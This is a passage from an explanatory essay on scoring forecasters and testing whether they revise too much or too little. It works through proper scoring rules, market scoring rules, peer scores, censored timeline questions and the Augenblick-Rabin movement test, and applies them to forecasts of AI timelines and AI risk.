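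If the event happens, those two weeks are the question's whole life, so p makes up the whole score. If it doesn't, p counts for only 2 weeks in 52. Leaving out the factor of 2 in the Brier score, which makes no difference to the best answer, the expected score is

0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

This average is lowest, and therefore best, when p is about 74%. A forecaster who believes 10% does best by reporting 74%, so the average is not a proper score, even though the Brier score is.

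The scorer can solve this by setting each day's weight in advance. If the scorer divides by the planned 52 weeks even when the question resolves early, the first term also shrinks by 2/52, and the best report is 10% again. Metaculus does this by counting each day between a question's resolution and its scheduled close as a zero. A forecaster who was right about something that happened early may therefore get a disappointingly small score.

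Good Judgment Open still had this flaw when Sempere and Lawsen wrote. Good Judgment told them that it had raised the problem during the original tournament, but that other participants had voted against correcting it. It also said that the platform its superforecasters used had a proper scoring rule. Sempere and Lawsen thought the flaw probably had little effect on the tournament's findings.

The flaw matters more for AI timelines, because most questions about them, such as "Will AI reach this level by 2030?", can resolve yes on any day but can resolve no only at the end. A critic who averages each forecaster's scores up to the day of the breakthrough will overrate people who always give high probabilities.

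Questions of this kind also call for revisions when there is no news. Sempere and Lawsen discuss a question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office within about six months. If the chance is 66% at the start and the event is equally likely at any time, the chance should fall to about 42% halfway through if he is still in office. A forecaster who stays at 66% has failed to revise. On questions about AI, the chance need not fall so steadily, because progress in the meantime may make the event more likely.

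### What each revision added

The log score makes it easy to separate a good start from good revising. The score of the last forecast equals the score of the first plus the gain from each revision:

last log score = first log score + sum of gains

The gain from a revision is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old, where both are probabilities of the outcome that occurred. B gains 1.50 by moving from 20% to 90%, while A gains 0.41 by moving from 60% to 90%. Both end with a log score of −0.11, but B gains more because its first forecast was worse, scoring −1.61 to A's −0.51.

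The time-averaged log score splits in the same way, except that each gain counts in proportion to how much of the question's life is left:

A: −0.51 + (0.30 × 0.41) = −0.39

B: −1.61 + (0.80 × 1.50) = −0.41

Another ten days of delay would have worsened B's score by 0.15 but A's by only about 0.04, so revising slowly does the most damage to the scores of forecasters who start far from the truth.

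Dividing each gain by the most the forecaster could have gained does not make the gains comparable, because it still favors a worse start. A achieved 79% of its possible gain and B, which started worse, achieved 93%, even though both finished on the same forecast.

### Why nobody should reward the gain alone

The gain measures revising. If forecasters know in advance that they will be judged only on the gain and not on their first forecast, they do best by starting with a forecast they don't believe.

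Suppose someone believes an event has a 60% chance and expects to learn the answer tomorrow. They will then revise to 100% or 0%, whichever is right, and that last forecast will have a log score of zero. Their gain will therefore be the log score of today's forecast with the sign reversed. Their expected gain is

if they say 60%: (0.6 × 0.51) + (0.4 × 0.92) = 0.67

if they say 10%: (0.6 × 2.30) + (0.4 × 0.11) = 1.42

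A forecaster can more than double its expected gain by saying 10% today and making a large correction tomorrow. If it says 1% today, the expected gain rises to 2.77.

The same thing happens with any proper scoring rule. What the forecaster will learn tomorrow doesn't depend on what they say today, so the expected score of the last forecast is the same whatever the first one is. The gain is the last score minus the first. Under a proper rule, an honest first forecast has the best expected score, so it leaves the smallest expected gain. A forecaster rewarded only for the gain, whether with money or with a reputation for changing their mind, therefore has a reason to make a dishonest first forecast.

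Gains are still useful for describing a record after the fact, as long as the first forecast's score is reported with them. The time-averaged score doesn't reward a dishonest first forecast, because that forecast counts against the forecaster for as long as it stands.

### Improving on somebody else's forecast

*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes a market scoring rule, which can be used to pay for improvement without rewarding a bad start. There is a single public forecast, which anyone may change. Once the answer is known, each person who changed the forecast receives the score of their new forecast minus the score of the one they replaced, or pays the difference if it is negative.

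Suppose a sponsor opens the market at 50%, Ruth moves the forecast to 70%, Omar moves it to 90%, and the event happens. With the log score, Ruth receives 0.34 and Omar 0.25. The sponsor pays 0.59 in total, the same as for a single move from 50% to 90%. The intermediate scores cancel out, so the total payment depends only on the opening and final forecasts, however many people take part.

Omar's baseline is Ruth's forecast, so he couldn't lower it to make himself look better. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) rely on the same principle in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. A forecaster's incentive to be honest doesn't change if the amount added to or subtracted from their score depends only on the outcome and other people's forecasts. Someone who believes 60% and finds the market at 50% expects to gain 0.02 by moving it to 60% and lose 0.73 by moving it to 10%.

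They would also gain nothing extra, on average, by pushing the forecast down to 10% today and correcting it when they learn the answer tomorrow. They would expect to lose 0.73 and then gain 1.42, for a total of 0.69. If they were honest on both days, they would expect to gain 0.02 and then 0.67, which is also 0.69. And if someone else corrects the forecast first, that person takes the gain, and whoever pushed it down is left with the loss.

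This protection can fail when traders plan ahead and can affect what others learn. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) gives an example in which an expert gets a private clue about a quantity on Sunday, the public gets a clue on Monday, and the expert gets another on Tuesday. The quantity is revealed on Wednesday. Each clue is equally likely to be too high or too low, always by the same unknown amount, so anyone who sees one that is too high and one that is too low can average them to get the exact answer.

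Under the log score, the expert does better by waiting to reveal Sunday's clue. If the expert reveals it right away, there is a 50% chance that Monday's clue will be of the opposite kind, in which case the market will know the answer before the expert can speak again. If the expert keeps quiet, there is a 75% chance that the three clues will include both kinds, and the expert can then announce the exact answer on Tuesday and collect the whole reward.

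Whether a forecaster gains by waiting depends on how the pieces of information affect each other's value. Ban recounts work by Chen and Waggoner, who found that traders reveal what they know at once if their pieces of information are substitutes, meaning that each is worth less once the other is public. If the pieces are complements, so that each makes the other more valuable, traders wait as long as they can. In cases between these two, they may lie. Ban proposes scaling each forecast's score according to when it was made, steeply enough that the forecaster no longer gains by waiting. This works in many cases, but not when the clues fit together as perfectly as they do in the example.

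An AI researcher who sees unreleased test results every month could be in the expert's position. A score that compares forecasters with each other gives the researcher a reason to withhold those results, because other people's ignorance improves the researcher's standing. One of the ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus told Sempere and Lawsen that they commented less often after realising it was better for them not to share. Scoring forecasters against a fixed baseline, such as Metaculus's 50%, doesn't create this incentive.

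Most people who publish AI timelines don't trade in a market of this kind, but a reader can still apply Hanson's idea by comparing each forecast with the consensus just before it appeared. Suppose the consensus on A and B's question was 40% at the start and on day 20, but had reached 85% by day 70. B's revision then scores 0.81 and A's only 0.06, because the consensus had already risen before A revised. First forecasts have to count too, and A's scores 0.41 while B's scores −0.69, so A is still ahead in total, by 0.46 to 0.12. The method needs a dated consensus on exactly the same question, and it works less well for forecasters so influential that the consensus follows them.

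### Forecasters who answered different questions

A and B answered the same question, but real forecasters seldom answer all the same ones, so raw averages favour whoever chose the easier questions. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.32 should skip every question where the true probability is between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. If the true probability is 30%, for example, a forecast of 30% has an expected score of 0.42, which would make their average worse. Someone who forecasts only whether next year's AI models will beat this year's can easily have a better average than someone who forecasts questions with uncertain outcomes.

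The Good Judgment Project dealt with this by converting each score into a z-score. It subtracted the group's mean on that question and divided the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the group's scores were. If the group's mean was 0.40 and the standard deviation 0.20, A's 0.230 would become −0.85, which is good because lower Brier scores are better. The project then averaged each person's z-scores over all the questions they had answered. In the competition, it gave people the group's mean score on questions they skipped, but Atanasov and colleagues left those scores out of their research.

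Metaculus uses a Peer score, which is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question. The scores on any question add up to zero. A forecaster's Peer score is zero for the days before they enter, so late entrants count as average for those days, much as they did in the Good Judgment Project.

A forecaster's average can also reflect luck rather than skill if they have answered few questions. When Metaculus first ranked people by average Peer score, the winners had all answered fewer than five. It then required at least 30 questions, and the winners were people who had answered between 30 and 40. Finally, it decided to bring everyone with fewer than 40 questions up to 40 by adding imaginary ones with a score of zero. Under that rule, someone who averages +30 on four resolved AI questions has an adjusted average of only +3.

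Even 40 questions can provide much less evidence if their outcomes are correlated. In tournaments, Metaculus usually gives less weight to questions that are highly correlated with others. Forecasts about AI need the same treatment, because one unexpectedly good model can settle a dozen questions about test scores at once, and a forecaster who got them all right may have correctly predicted only that model's performance.

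These comparisons are limited because they depend on who else answered the question. An average Peer score against specialists may reflect more skill than a high score against beginners.

Ranking forecasters can also reward exaggeration in a way that averaging their scores doesn't. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance, another believes it has a 90% chance, and only the better score wins a prize. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so she thinks she has a 20% chance of winning. If she says 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, so she thinks her chance is 80%. First place in a contest with few questions may therefore reflect exaggeration as well as luck.

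### Questions that are still open

Metaculus doesn't score questions that it annuls or resolves as "ambiguous". Its *FAQ* explains that the site annuls a question if events overturn one of its assumptions, and resolves it as ambiguous if nobody can tell what happened. A conditional forecast is also annulled if its condition isn't met, so a forecast that applies only if no government halts AI training would go unscored if one did. Anyone who reports a forecaster's average score should also say how many questions went unscored, since a person who favours vague questions may have few failures on record.

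Other questions have not resolved yet, and for AI timelines those are often the most important. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) shows that scoring only the events that have already happened can rank the wrong forecaster first. In its simulation, five forecasters predicted when each of 10,000 products would fail. One used all the available information correctly, and another had the same information but predicted failures too early.

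After four months about 21% of the products had failed. When Taggart and colleagues scored only those, the forecaster who predicted failures too early did better than the one who was right, because only the early failures had happened by then. The same could easily happen with AI at the end of 2026, after a year in which many things arrived sooner than expected. Scoring only the forecasts about what AI has already achieved will favour people who always expect things soon.

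The remedy is to include every question and score each one up to a common cut-off date. A timeline contains many yes-or-no forecasts, one for each date by which the event might have happened, and the scorer can grade those whose dates have passed. Suppose that in January 2025 two people forecast when AI would reach some level, and that it has not done so by the end of 2026:

| Forecaster | Chance by end of 2025 | Chance by end of 2026 | Average Brier score so far |
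|---|---|---|---|
| Expects it soon | 10% | 30% | 0.100 |
| Expects it later | 2% | 8% | 0.007 |

The second forecaster is ahead, but someone who had said "never" would have a perfect score so far. A partial score measures only how well people forecast the period up to the cut-off. In the simulation, a well-informed forecaster whose predicted failure dates were always too late beat a less informed but unbiased one when the cut-off was six months, and lost when it was twelve. The scorer should therefore choose the cut-off before looking at the results. A reader who cares about the 2030s shouldn't rely much on a score that stops in 2026.

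Taggart and colleagues show that a scorer can still use a forecast published as only a few quantiles, by treating any forecast or actual date after the cut-off as the cut-off. For the date by which a forecaster gave the event a 10% chance of happening, the penalty is 0.1 for each year the date was too early and 0.9 for each year it was too late. If that date was the end of 2025 and the event hasn't happened by the end of 2026, the penalty so far is 0.1.

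A mean date cannot be scored properly in this way. Two people can agree on every probability up to 2026 and still have mean dates decades apart if one of them thinks the event might take centuries. Medians can be scored, but it often takes years for their scores to differ. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2026, a median of 2028 and a median of 2060 both have a penalty of zero.

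## Testing whether revisions are too small or too large

Forecasts can't be scored until the outcomes are known, but some mistakes in revising them can be detected earlier. As the example of Omar waiting for a test result showed, today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities a forecaster might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

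An outsider can't directly check whether a forecaster's revisions are too small or too large, because a record contains only the forecasts the forecaster made, not the ones they would have made if the evidence had gone the other way. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) derives a consequence of rational updating that an outsider can check without knowing what evidence the forecaster saw.

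### Movement should match the fall in uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin compare a forecast's movement with its uncertainty reduction. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast, so going from 20% to 50% and then to 80% gives 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability, so it is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Uncertainty reduction is the amount by which p(1 − p) falls from the first forecast to the last. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average, whatever kind of evidence arrives.

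The proof is short. For a single revision from p to q,

movement − uncertainty reduction

= (q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)]

= (2p − 1)(p − q)

Before the evidence arrives, the forecaster knows p but not q. Since q must equal p on average, p − q averages zero, and multiplying it by the fixed number 2p − 1 leaves the average at zero. The same is true of every later revision, and therefore of the whole record.

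Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two fair coins, tossed one after the other. The claim is that both will land heads, which has a 25% chance at the start. There are four equally likely results:

| Tosses | Forecasts | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |

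The average movement is 3/16, which equals the fall in uncertainty from 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16 at the start to zero at the end. A forecaster who overreacted to a first head by jumping to 80% would have an average movement of about 0.35, almost twice the initial uncertainty.

The expression (2p − 1)(p − q) is positive when a forecast moves towards 50% and negative when it moves away. Too much movement is therefore a sign of forecasts that keep drifting back towards the middle. Augenblick and Rabin show that several familiar errors have this effect or the opposite one. They model each error by raising either the old odds or the likelihood ratio to a power. Here is where each would take Omar from 20%, after evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 or of 1/4:

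| How Omar revises | After supporting evidence | After contrary evidence | Average movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 50% | 6% | Right |
| Overreacts (squares the likelihood ratio) | 80% | 2% | Too much |
| Underreacts (takes its square root) | 33% | 11% | Too little |
| Half forgets earlier evidence (takes the square root of the old odds) | 67% | 11% | Too much |
| Clings to his view (squares the old odds) | 20% | 2% | Too little |

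In the last row, Omar's forecast doesn't change after supporting evidence, because he exaggerates his initial doubts by just enough to cancel it. An outsider can use the test to detect that a forecaster moves too much, but not to determine whether the forecaster exaggerates new evidence or forgets old evidence.

We can also use the equality to estimate how much revising is normal. Someone who starts at 50% should expect a total movement of 0.25 by the time they know the answer. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, which is about the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, Thomas Kwa points out that this takes about 2,500 revisions of one percentage point each. Over ten years, that is four or five a week. A commenter replied with the opposite case, in which the catastrophe is equally likely to come in any week of those ten years, without warning.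 The forecast should then fall by only about 0.1 percentage points in most weeks, and nearly all the expected movement comes from the possibility of one enormous jump. Kwa and the commenter agreed that both patterns can be rational and that people shouldn't aim for a particular number of revisions. How often an AI forecaster should revise depends on how the evidence arrives, so we can learn little from just counting its revisions.

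### What the test finds in people and markets

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events for the Good Judgment Project between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved about 20% more than their uncertainty fell, which fits the finding that the project's accurate forecasters revised in small steps. Careless typing is unlikely to explain the extra movement, because random errors in the reported numbers would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for forecasts near 50% to produce that much.

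People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to have the same problem in the second half. The correlation was 0.23 across all participants, many of whom had made few forecasts, and 0.71 among those who had made more than the average number. If AI forecasters' habits are as stable, a reader could learn something about how they revise long-range forecasts by testing them on questions that resolve soon. But the project paid its volunteers for taking part, not for accuracy, and people whose reputations depend on their forecasts may revise more carefully.

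Betting markets came much closer to the ideal. In more than seven million transactions on Betfair, a British betting exchange, the odds during sports matches moved 4.6% more than uncertainty fell. Augenblick and Rabin suspected that tiny bets added noise, and when they left those out, the excess fell to 1.2%.

The baseball website Fangraphs estimates each team's chance of winning after every play. When tested, its forecasts moved about 7% too little. Fangraphs looks up how often teams in similar situations have won, which should keep its probabilities well calibrated. But its forecasts can still change in ways that break Bayes' rule, because the algorithm may use a fact about the game at one moment and leave it out at the next. Similarly, a forecaster who bases every forecast only on the latest piece of news, and interprets that news correctly, will be calibrated but will swing back and forth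 without ever becoming more certain.

A single ratio can also hide errors that cancel out. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. An AI forecaster with this habit would revise too much after each minor product launch and too little after a real breakthrough, and their total movement might look about right. A reader who has the dates and reasons for each revision can check the revisions after minor and major news separately.

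### One record is not enough

Suppose an AI forecaster's record on a question that is still open reads 50%, 40%, 25%, 35%, 60%. The movement is

0.01 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.0625 = 0.105

Meanwhile, uncertainty has fallen only from 0.25 to 0.24. Movement is more than ten times the uncertainty reduction, but this doesn't show that the forecaster is erratic, because the two quantities are equal only on average and can differ widely in a single record. If the answer turned out to be yes, the final jump from 60% to 100% would add 0.16, bringing total movement to 0.265. The total uncertainty reduction would be 0.25, so the two would be nearly equal, as the rule predicts.

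Augenblick and Rabin calculated how much movement would make a single record suspicious. For records that start at 50% and end in certainty, movement averages 0.25 and can never be negative. At most 5% of them can therefore reach a movement of 5, because a larger share would push the average above 0.25. By also using a limit on how much movement can vary between records, Augenblick and Rabin lowered this cutoff to 2.69. They proved a cutoff of 2.07 by another method, and their calculations suggest that the true one is about 1.31. Each swing from 10% to 90% or back adds 0.64 to the movement, so a forecaster would need about four swings to reach 2.69. The critic's figure of 0.105 is far below all of these cutoffs.

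Omar followed Bayes' rule exactly, but by the time the answer was known, his forecasts' total movement was 0.22, more than his initial uncertainty of 0.16. Anyone who judged him on that question alone would wrongly conclude that he overreacts.

A single record with very little movement proves even less. Suppose a politician has a 50% chance of getting through a 100-day campaign without a gaffe and will win only if he does. Each day without a gaffe should raise his chance of winning by about half a point. If he wins, a perfect forecaster will have gone from 50% to 100% with total movement of less than 0.003.

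To test one person, a reader therefore has to combine many records. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main test only when the total movement is at least 3. A resolved question that started at 50% contributes 0.25 on average, so a dozen would be enough. A threat analyst whose forecasts start at 5% would need more than 60. Even then, the test often misses moderate faults. In one set of simulations, forecasters gave evidence somewhat too little weight, and the test detected this 13% of the time with ten records and 63% of the time with a hundred. Correlated questions count for less here too.

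Small errors in the reported probabilities push the test's result upwards. If the probabilities vary at random around what the forecaster believes, each revision gains extra movement equal to twice the variance of that noise. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to AI agents, corrects for this extra movement. The effect of rounding is less predictable, though in one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, rounding to the nearest 10% raised the ratio by about 9%.

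Even with plenty of data, the test misses certain mistakes. It can't detect a bad revision that starts from exactly 50%, because 2p − 1 is then zero. Someone who always went from 50% to 75%, whatever the evidence, would pass the test on those revisions. The test also has little power to detect a bad first forecast, which may help a reader who wants to judge revisions separately from the first forecast.

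More seriously, the test doesn't penalise delay. Someone who ignored the first coin until the second landed would stay at 25% and then go to 100% or 0%, and their average movement would still be 3/16. Likewise, an AI forecaster that reads every important report six months late but then revises by the right amount will pass. A reader who cares about delay has to measure it from the dates in the record.

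On the other hand, a large revision doesn't count as overreaction under the test if it is large only because evidence has built up since the last one. Baley and Turén (2024), in *Lumpy Forecasts*, found that professional inflation forecasters revise infrequently and by large amounts. They explain this partly by supposing that each revision has a fixed cost, so that small ones aren't worth making. An AI forecaster that publishes twice a year may likewise make a large revision because it reflects six months of evidence.

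### Why a list of AGI dates can't be tested

This kind of test doesn't work on the dates that timeline forecasters publish. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values could come from a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule. Probabilities have to stay between 0% and 100%, which gives a scale for judging whether a change is large, but dates have no such limits. A five-year revision is very large for someone who was sure of the date to within a year, but small for someone who thought AGI might take centuries.

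If the forecaster also publishes a spread, a version of the rule applies to the mean date. The squared changes in the mean should equal, on average, the fall in the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Suppose two forecasters each move their mean date by three years, a squared change of 9. The first has a standard deviation of ten years, and so a variance of 100. If the standard deviation narrowed to about nine and a half years, the fall in variance would match the squared change. The second has a standard deviation of two years, and so a variance of 4. That forecaster should expect squared changes to total only 4 over the question's whole life, and has already exceeded that with one revision. Even so, a total of 9 or more could happen by chance up to 44% of the time.

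Most published AGI dates are medians, and even this rule does not apply to medians. A forecaster might give a 60% chance that AGI will arrive in 2028 and a 40% chance that it will arrive in 2060, which makes the median 2028. If the forecaster will learn next year which date is right, the median has a 60% chance of staying at 2028 and a 40% chance of jumping to 2060, so the expected median next year is about 2041. The forecaster can predict this average shift of almost 13 years even though nothing is wrong with the forecast.

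A reader can avoid this problem by asking for the probability that AGI will arrive by a fixed date, such as the end of 2030, and following that probability over time. If a forecaster publishes a probability for every year, the reader can treat each year as a separate claim and add up the movement and the uncertainty reduction across all of them. A list of medians, like the one *AI 2027* has published, isn't enough to show whether a forecaster has moved too much or too little.

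### Steady drift

A forecast that creeps in one direction for months seems to break the martingale rule. In a Facebook post, Yudkowsky complained about watching other people "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", and wondered whether Metaculus would do better to predict what its own forecast would be in three years. The blogger Scott Alexander was puzzled by a Metaculus forecast that fell almost every day. If a share price did that, investors would bet on further falls until the pattern disappeared.

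Gregory Lewis, who writes about forecasting, replied that a good forecast should often drift steadily, because likely small moves in one direction can offset an unlikely large move in the other. Greenblatt also noted this offsetting effect.

Take an event that has a 10% chance of happening in each year that it hasn't happened yet, and a question about whether it will happen within five years. The chance that it won't is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or 59%, so the first forecast should be 41%. As with the question about Thailand's prime minister, the forecast should fall if nothing happens:

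| Years left | Probability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 41% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 0 | 0% |

Every revision in the table is downward, and the forecaster could have written them all out on the first day, but they still couldn't have lowered the first forecast to account for them. After one year, there is a 10% chance that the event has happened and the forecast has jumped to 100%, and a 90% chance that the forecast has fallen to 34%, so the average is still 41%. A commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* gets the same numbers with the example of a ten-sided die rolled once a day.

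If nothing happens for five years, the total movement is only 0.034, although uncertainty has fallen by 0.242. A perfect forecaster will produce that record 59% of the time, even though it looks sluggish on its own. The likelihood ratio in favour of sluggishness is therefore at most 1.7 (100% divided by 59%), even if sluggish forecasters always produce such a steady decline.

If AGI had a constant 10% chance of arriving each year until it arrived, the correct median forecast would always be about six and a half years away, so the median date would slip by a year for every year in which AGI didn't arrive. A forecast can therefore be correct even if it follows the pattern people sometimes make fun of, in which a technology is always the same number of years away.

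Lewis argued that drift is normal even without a deadline. A forecaster who gives the French president a 60% chance of re-election probably thinks the next piece of news is more likely to be good for the president than bad. Good news might raise the forecast to 63%, while bad news, being more of a surprise, might lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely, the average forecast is still 60%. Several small rises in a row would not be unusual.

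Forecasters should therefore usually expect to become more confident in what they already believe. Repeated movement against their existing view is more suspicious. A gradual rise from 80% to 90% gives a reader little reason to object. But if a forecaster starts at 10% and rises a few points after every major AI release, the reader should ask why those releases keep surprising the forecaster.

*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* checked about 1,000 yes-or-no questions for sluggishness by testing whether a change in the forecast on one day predicted the change on the next. On most questions, a rise was more likely to be followed by a fall, probably because the forecasts were noisy. The questions with the most forecasters showed slight momentum from one day to the next, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1, but the effect was gone by the second day. This is reassuring about Metaculus's short-term forecasts,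 but a test covering a few days can't rule out the slowness Yudkowsky complained about, where people take years to catch up.

Lewis suggested a better way to detect sluggishness: comparing forecasters' calibration early and late in a question's life. If events a forecaster rates at 80% happen about 80% of the time when the question is new, but 95% of the time when it is about to close, the forecaster is responding too weakly to the evidence that arrives in between. The comparison requires a large number of resolved questions, which few AI forecasters have.

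### Expecting to become more worried

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed predictable revisions about AI risk in an essay written soon after GPT-4's release in 2023. He agrees that the direction of a revision can be predictable. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should also be 99% sure that opening a newspaper with the result will raise their confidence. But he noticed that many people became much more worried about AI each time they tried a better model, even when they had expected models to improve. He thought he had made this mistake himself.

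Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their forecast today should be

(80% × 50%) + (20% × 10%) = 42%

Carlsmith thinks that in practice people answer based on how worried they feel now, and may say 10%. Or they may try to imagine a very capable GPT-6 but underestimate how much it would frighten them, and so put the risk in that case at only 20%, which gives an overall forecast of 18%. When the model arrives and the risk suddenly seems like 50%, they treat its abilities as new evidence, even though they had already thought those abilities likely.

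Carlsmith offers his own forecast as an example. In 2021, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then at 65%, which implied a risk of only about 8% if the systems were built. When he imagined facing machines that outdid humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he realised he would be more worried than that, so 5% was too low.

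The martingale rule also implies that the chance of a forecast ever reaching x times its present value is at most 1/x. A forecaster should therefore see at most a 50% chance that their probability will ever double, and at most a 10% chance that it will ever become ten times as large. If a 1% forecast had a 20% chance of rising to 10%, that possibility alone would contribute 2% to the average future forecast, which must equal 1%.

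The limit is strictest for very low forecasts. Carlsmith mentions the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate of one in five million for AI catastrophe, which Thorstad later thought was too high. Someone with that estimate should see at most a one in 10,000 chance of ever raising it to 0.2%. The same limit applies to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

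A single ordinary revision doesn't come close to breaking this limit. Greenblatt raised his forecast for the full automation of AI research from 15% to 26%, a factor of about 1.7, and a forecaster at 15% can have up to a 58% chance of reaching 26% at some point. A reader can learn more from the revisions of a large group. If most forecasters in the group start at 5% and later move above 10%, they probably started too low, unless they were all reacting to the same unlikely event.

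Carlsmith also describes a case in which someone should expect to become more worried about something they think is unlikely. A person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is a waterfall, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill them, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile down will say so. The person will probably see no sign, in which case the risk will rise to 10%. A sceptic about AI catastrophe who expects AGI within decades can be in a similar position, because each year of rapid progress makes it more likely that AGI will arrive in that time but doesn't show how dangerous it would be. The rise should be small, though, and if the person in the boat went from 8% to 50% on seeing no sign, something else must have changed.

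Sometimes a forecaster revises a number because they have noticed a mistake. Carlsmith more than doubled his 5% soon after publishing it, and he doubts that he had received enough new evidence to justify that. He recommends saying "oops" and moving to the better number instead of staying near the old one to look consistent. The martingale rule describes a forecaster who has already thought everything through, which nobody has done. If a revision is too large for the new evidence, a reader should therefore check whether the forecaster has admitted that the earlier number was wrong. If not, the revision may well be an overreaction.

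### Do revisions predict errors?

Economists have tested revisions for decades, mostly with forecasts of inflation and growth. In 1987, William Nordhaus proposed checking whether one revision to a forecast predicts the next. If people who raised their forecast last quarter usually raise it again this quarter, they are absorbing news too slowly. The test can be run before outcomes are known, so a reader could try it on AGI forecasts today. But if a question about whether something will happen by a deadline is still open, the event hasn't happened yet. In the example of the 10% yearly chance, every revision on such a question is downward, so the test would make a perfect forecaster look slow. The test works only if the sample also includes the questions on which the event happened.

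Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, used outcomes as well. Their test compares each revision with the error that remains after it, by fitting the equation

outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast)

If b is zero, revisions are the right size on average. If b is positive, they tend to be too small, and if b is negative, they tend to be too large. Suppose a is zero, b is 0.5, and a forecaster has raised an inflation forecast from 2% to 3%. Inflation will then tend to come in at 3.5%, so the forecaster should have raised the forecast by 1.5 points instead of 1.

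In the United States and other countries, Coibion and Gorodnichenko found widespread signs that the average forecast of a group absorbs information too slowly. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, found the same for the average of US inflation forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, but the opposite for individual forecasters. When an individual revised upwards, inflation tended to come in below the new forecast.

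Both can be true because forecasters have different information. Suppose everyone expects inflation of 2%, but it will turn out to be 4%. Each forecaster gets a private clue with a random error, typically as large as the surprises in inflation itself. The right response is to move halfway towards the clue, but the forecasters are overconfident and move 70% of the way. A forecaster whose clue points to 6% therefore predicts 4.8%. Over many occasions, inflation after such a clue averages only 4%, so this forecaster has overreacted.

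Across the group, though, the errors in the clues cancel out. The average clue correctly points to 4%, but the average forecast has moved only 70% of the way there, to 3.4%. The group has moved too little even though every member moved further than their own clue justified. In this example, b is about −0.3 for individuals and +0.4 for the average.

A slow-moving consensus on Metaculus or in a survey of AI experts is therefore not evidence that any individual forecaster revises too slowly. When many people with separate information have all moved their forecasts the same way, there may even be reason to move further than the consensus. This reasoning is weaker for AI news that everybody reads at once, such as a published test result, because a flaw in that result misleads the whole group, and averaging their forecasts doesn't cancel the error.

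Economists disagree about why individual forecasters revise too much. Broer and Kohlhas attribute it to overconfidence. They found that forecasters overreacted to some public information and underreacted to other public information, and they suggest that both happen because people overrate their own information relative to everyone else's. Hagenhoff and Lustenhouwer (2020), in *The role of stickiness, extrapolation and past consensus forecasts in macroeconomic expectations*, instead model forecasters who stay close to their previous forecast, exaggerate news about the present, and rely heavily on the last published consensus. Such forecasters respond too little to news that mostly concerns the distant future and too much to news about the current quarter. Hagenhoff and Lustenhouwer also calculate that between 20% and 50% of the forecasters they studied would have done better to submit the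 last consensus every time.

If AI forecasters behave as this model describes, they will revise too much after a striking new product and too little after evidence about longer-term trends. Nobody can run the economists' regression on AGI dates until AGI arrives, but a reader could run it on forecasts of next year's test scores. At the end of 2026, the result would still depend heavily on one shared surprise. Recent progress was faster than expected, which made most revisions towards faster progress look too small. To tell whether forecasters habitually underreact or were just surprised once, a reader would also need forecasts from years when AI progressed more slowly than expected.

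## What forecasting tournaments show about revising and accuracy

A forecaster can pass the tests for underreaction and overreaction and still forecast badly, for example if they respond correctly to the evidence they have but have very little of it. Atanasov and colleagues used all four years of the Good Judgment Project's tournament to test whether people's revision habits predict their accuracy. This test requires many people who revised many forecasts on questions whose answers later became known, and the tournament provided them.

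### Habits on one half of the questions, accuracy on the other

Atanasov and colleagues studied 515 people who forecast alone, without seeing one another's numbers, and revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. The 481 questions were all geopolitical, and half lasted 81 days or less.

The researchers measured how many different forecasts a person made per question, how large the steps between them were, and how often the person re-entered the same number. In their example, someone puts the chance that Bashar al-Assad will lose the Syrian presidency by a certain date at 25%, enters 25% again, moves to 45% and later drops to 9%. That person has made three different forecasts in steps averaging 28 percentage points, and one of the four entries was a repeat. The average forecaster made 2.0 forecasts per question (a first forecast and one revision) and moved 20 points at a time.

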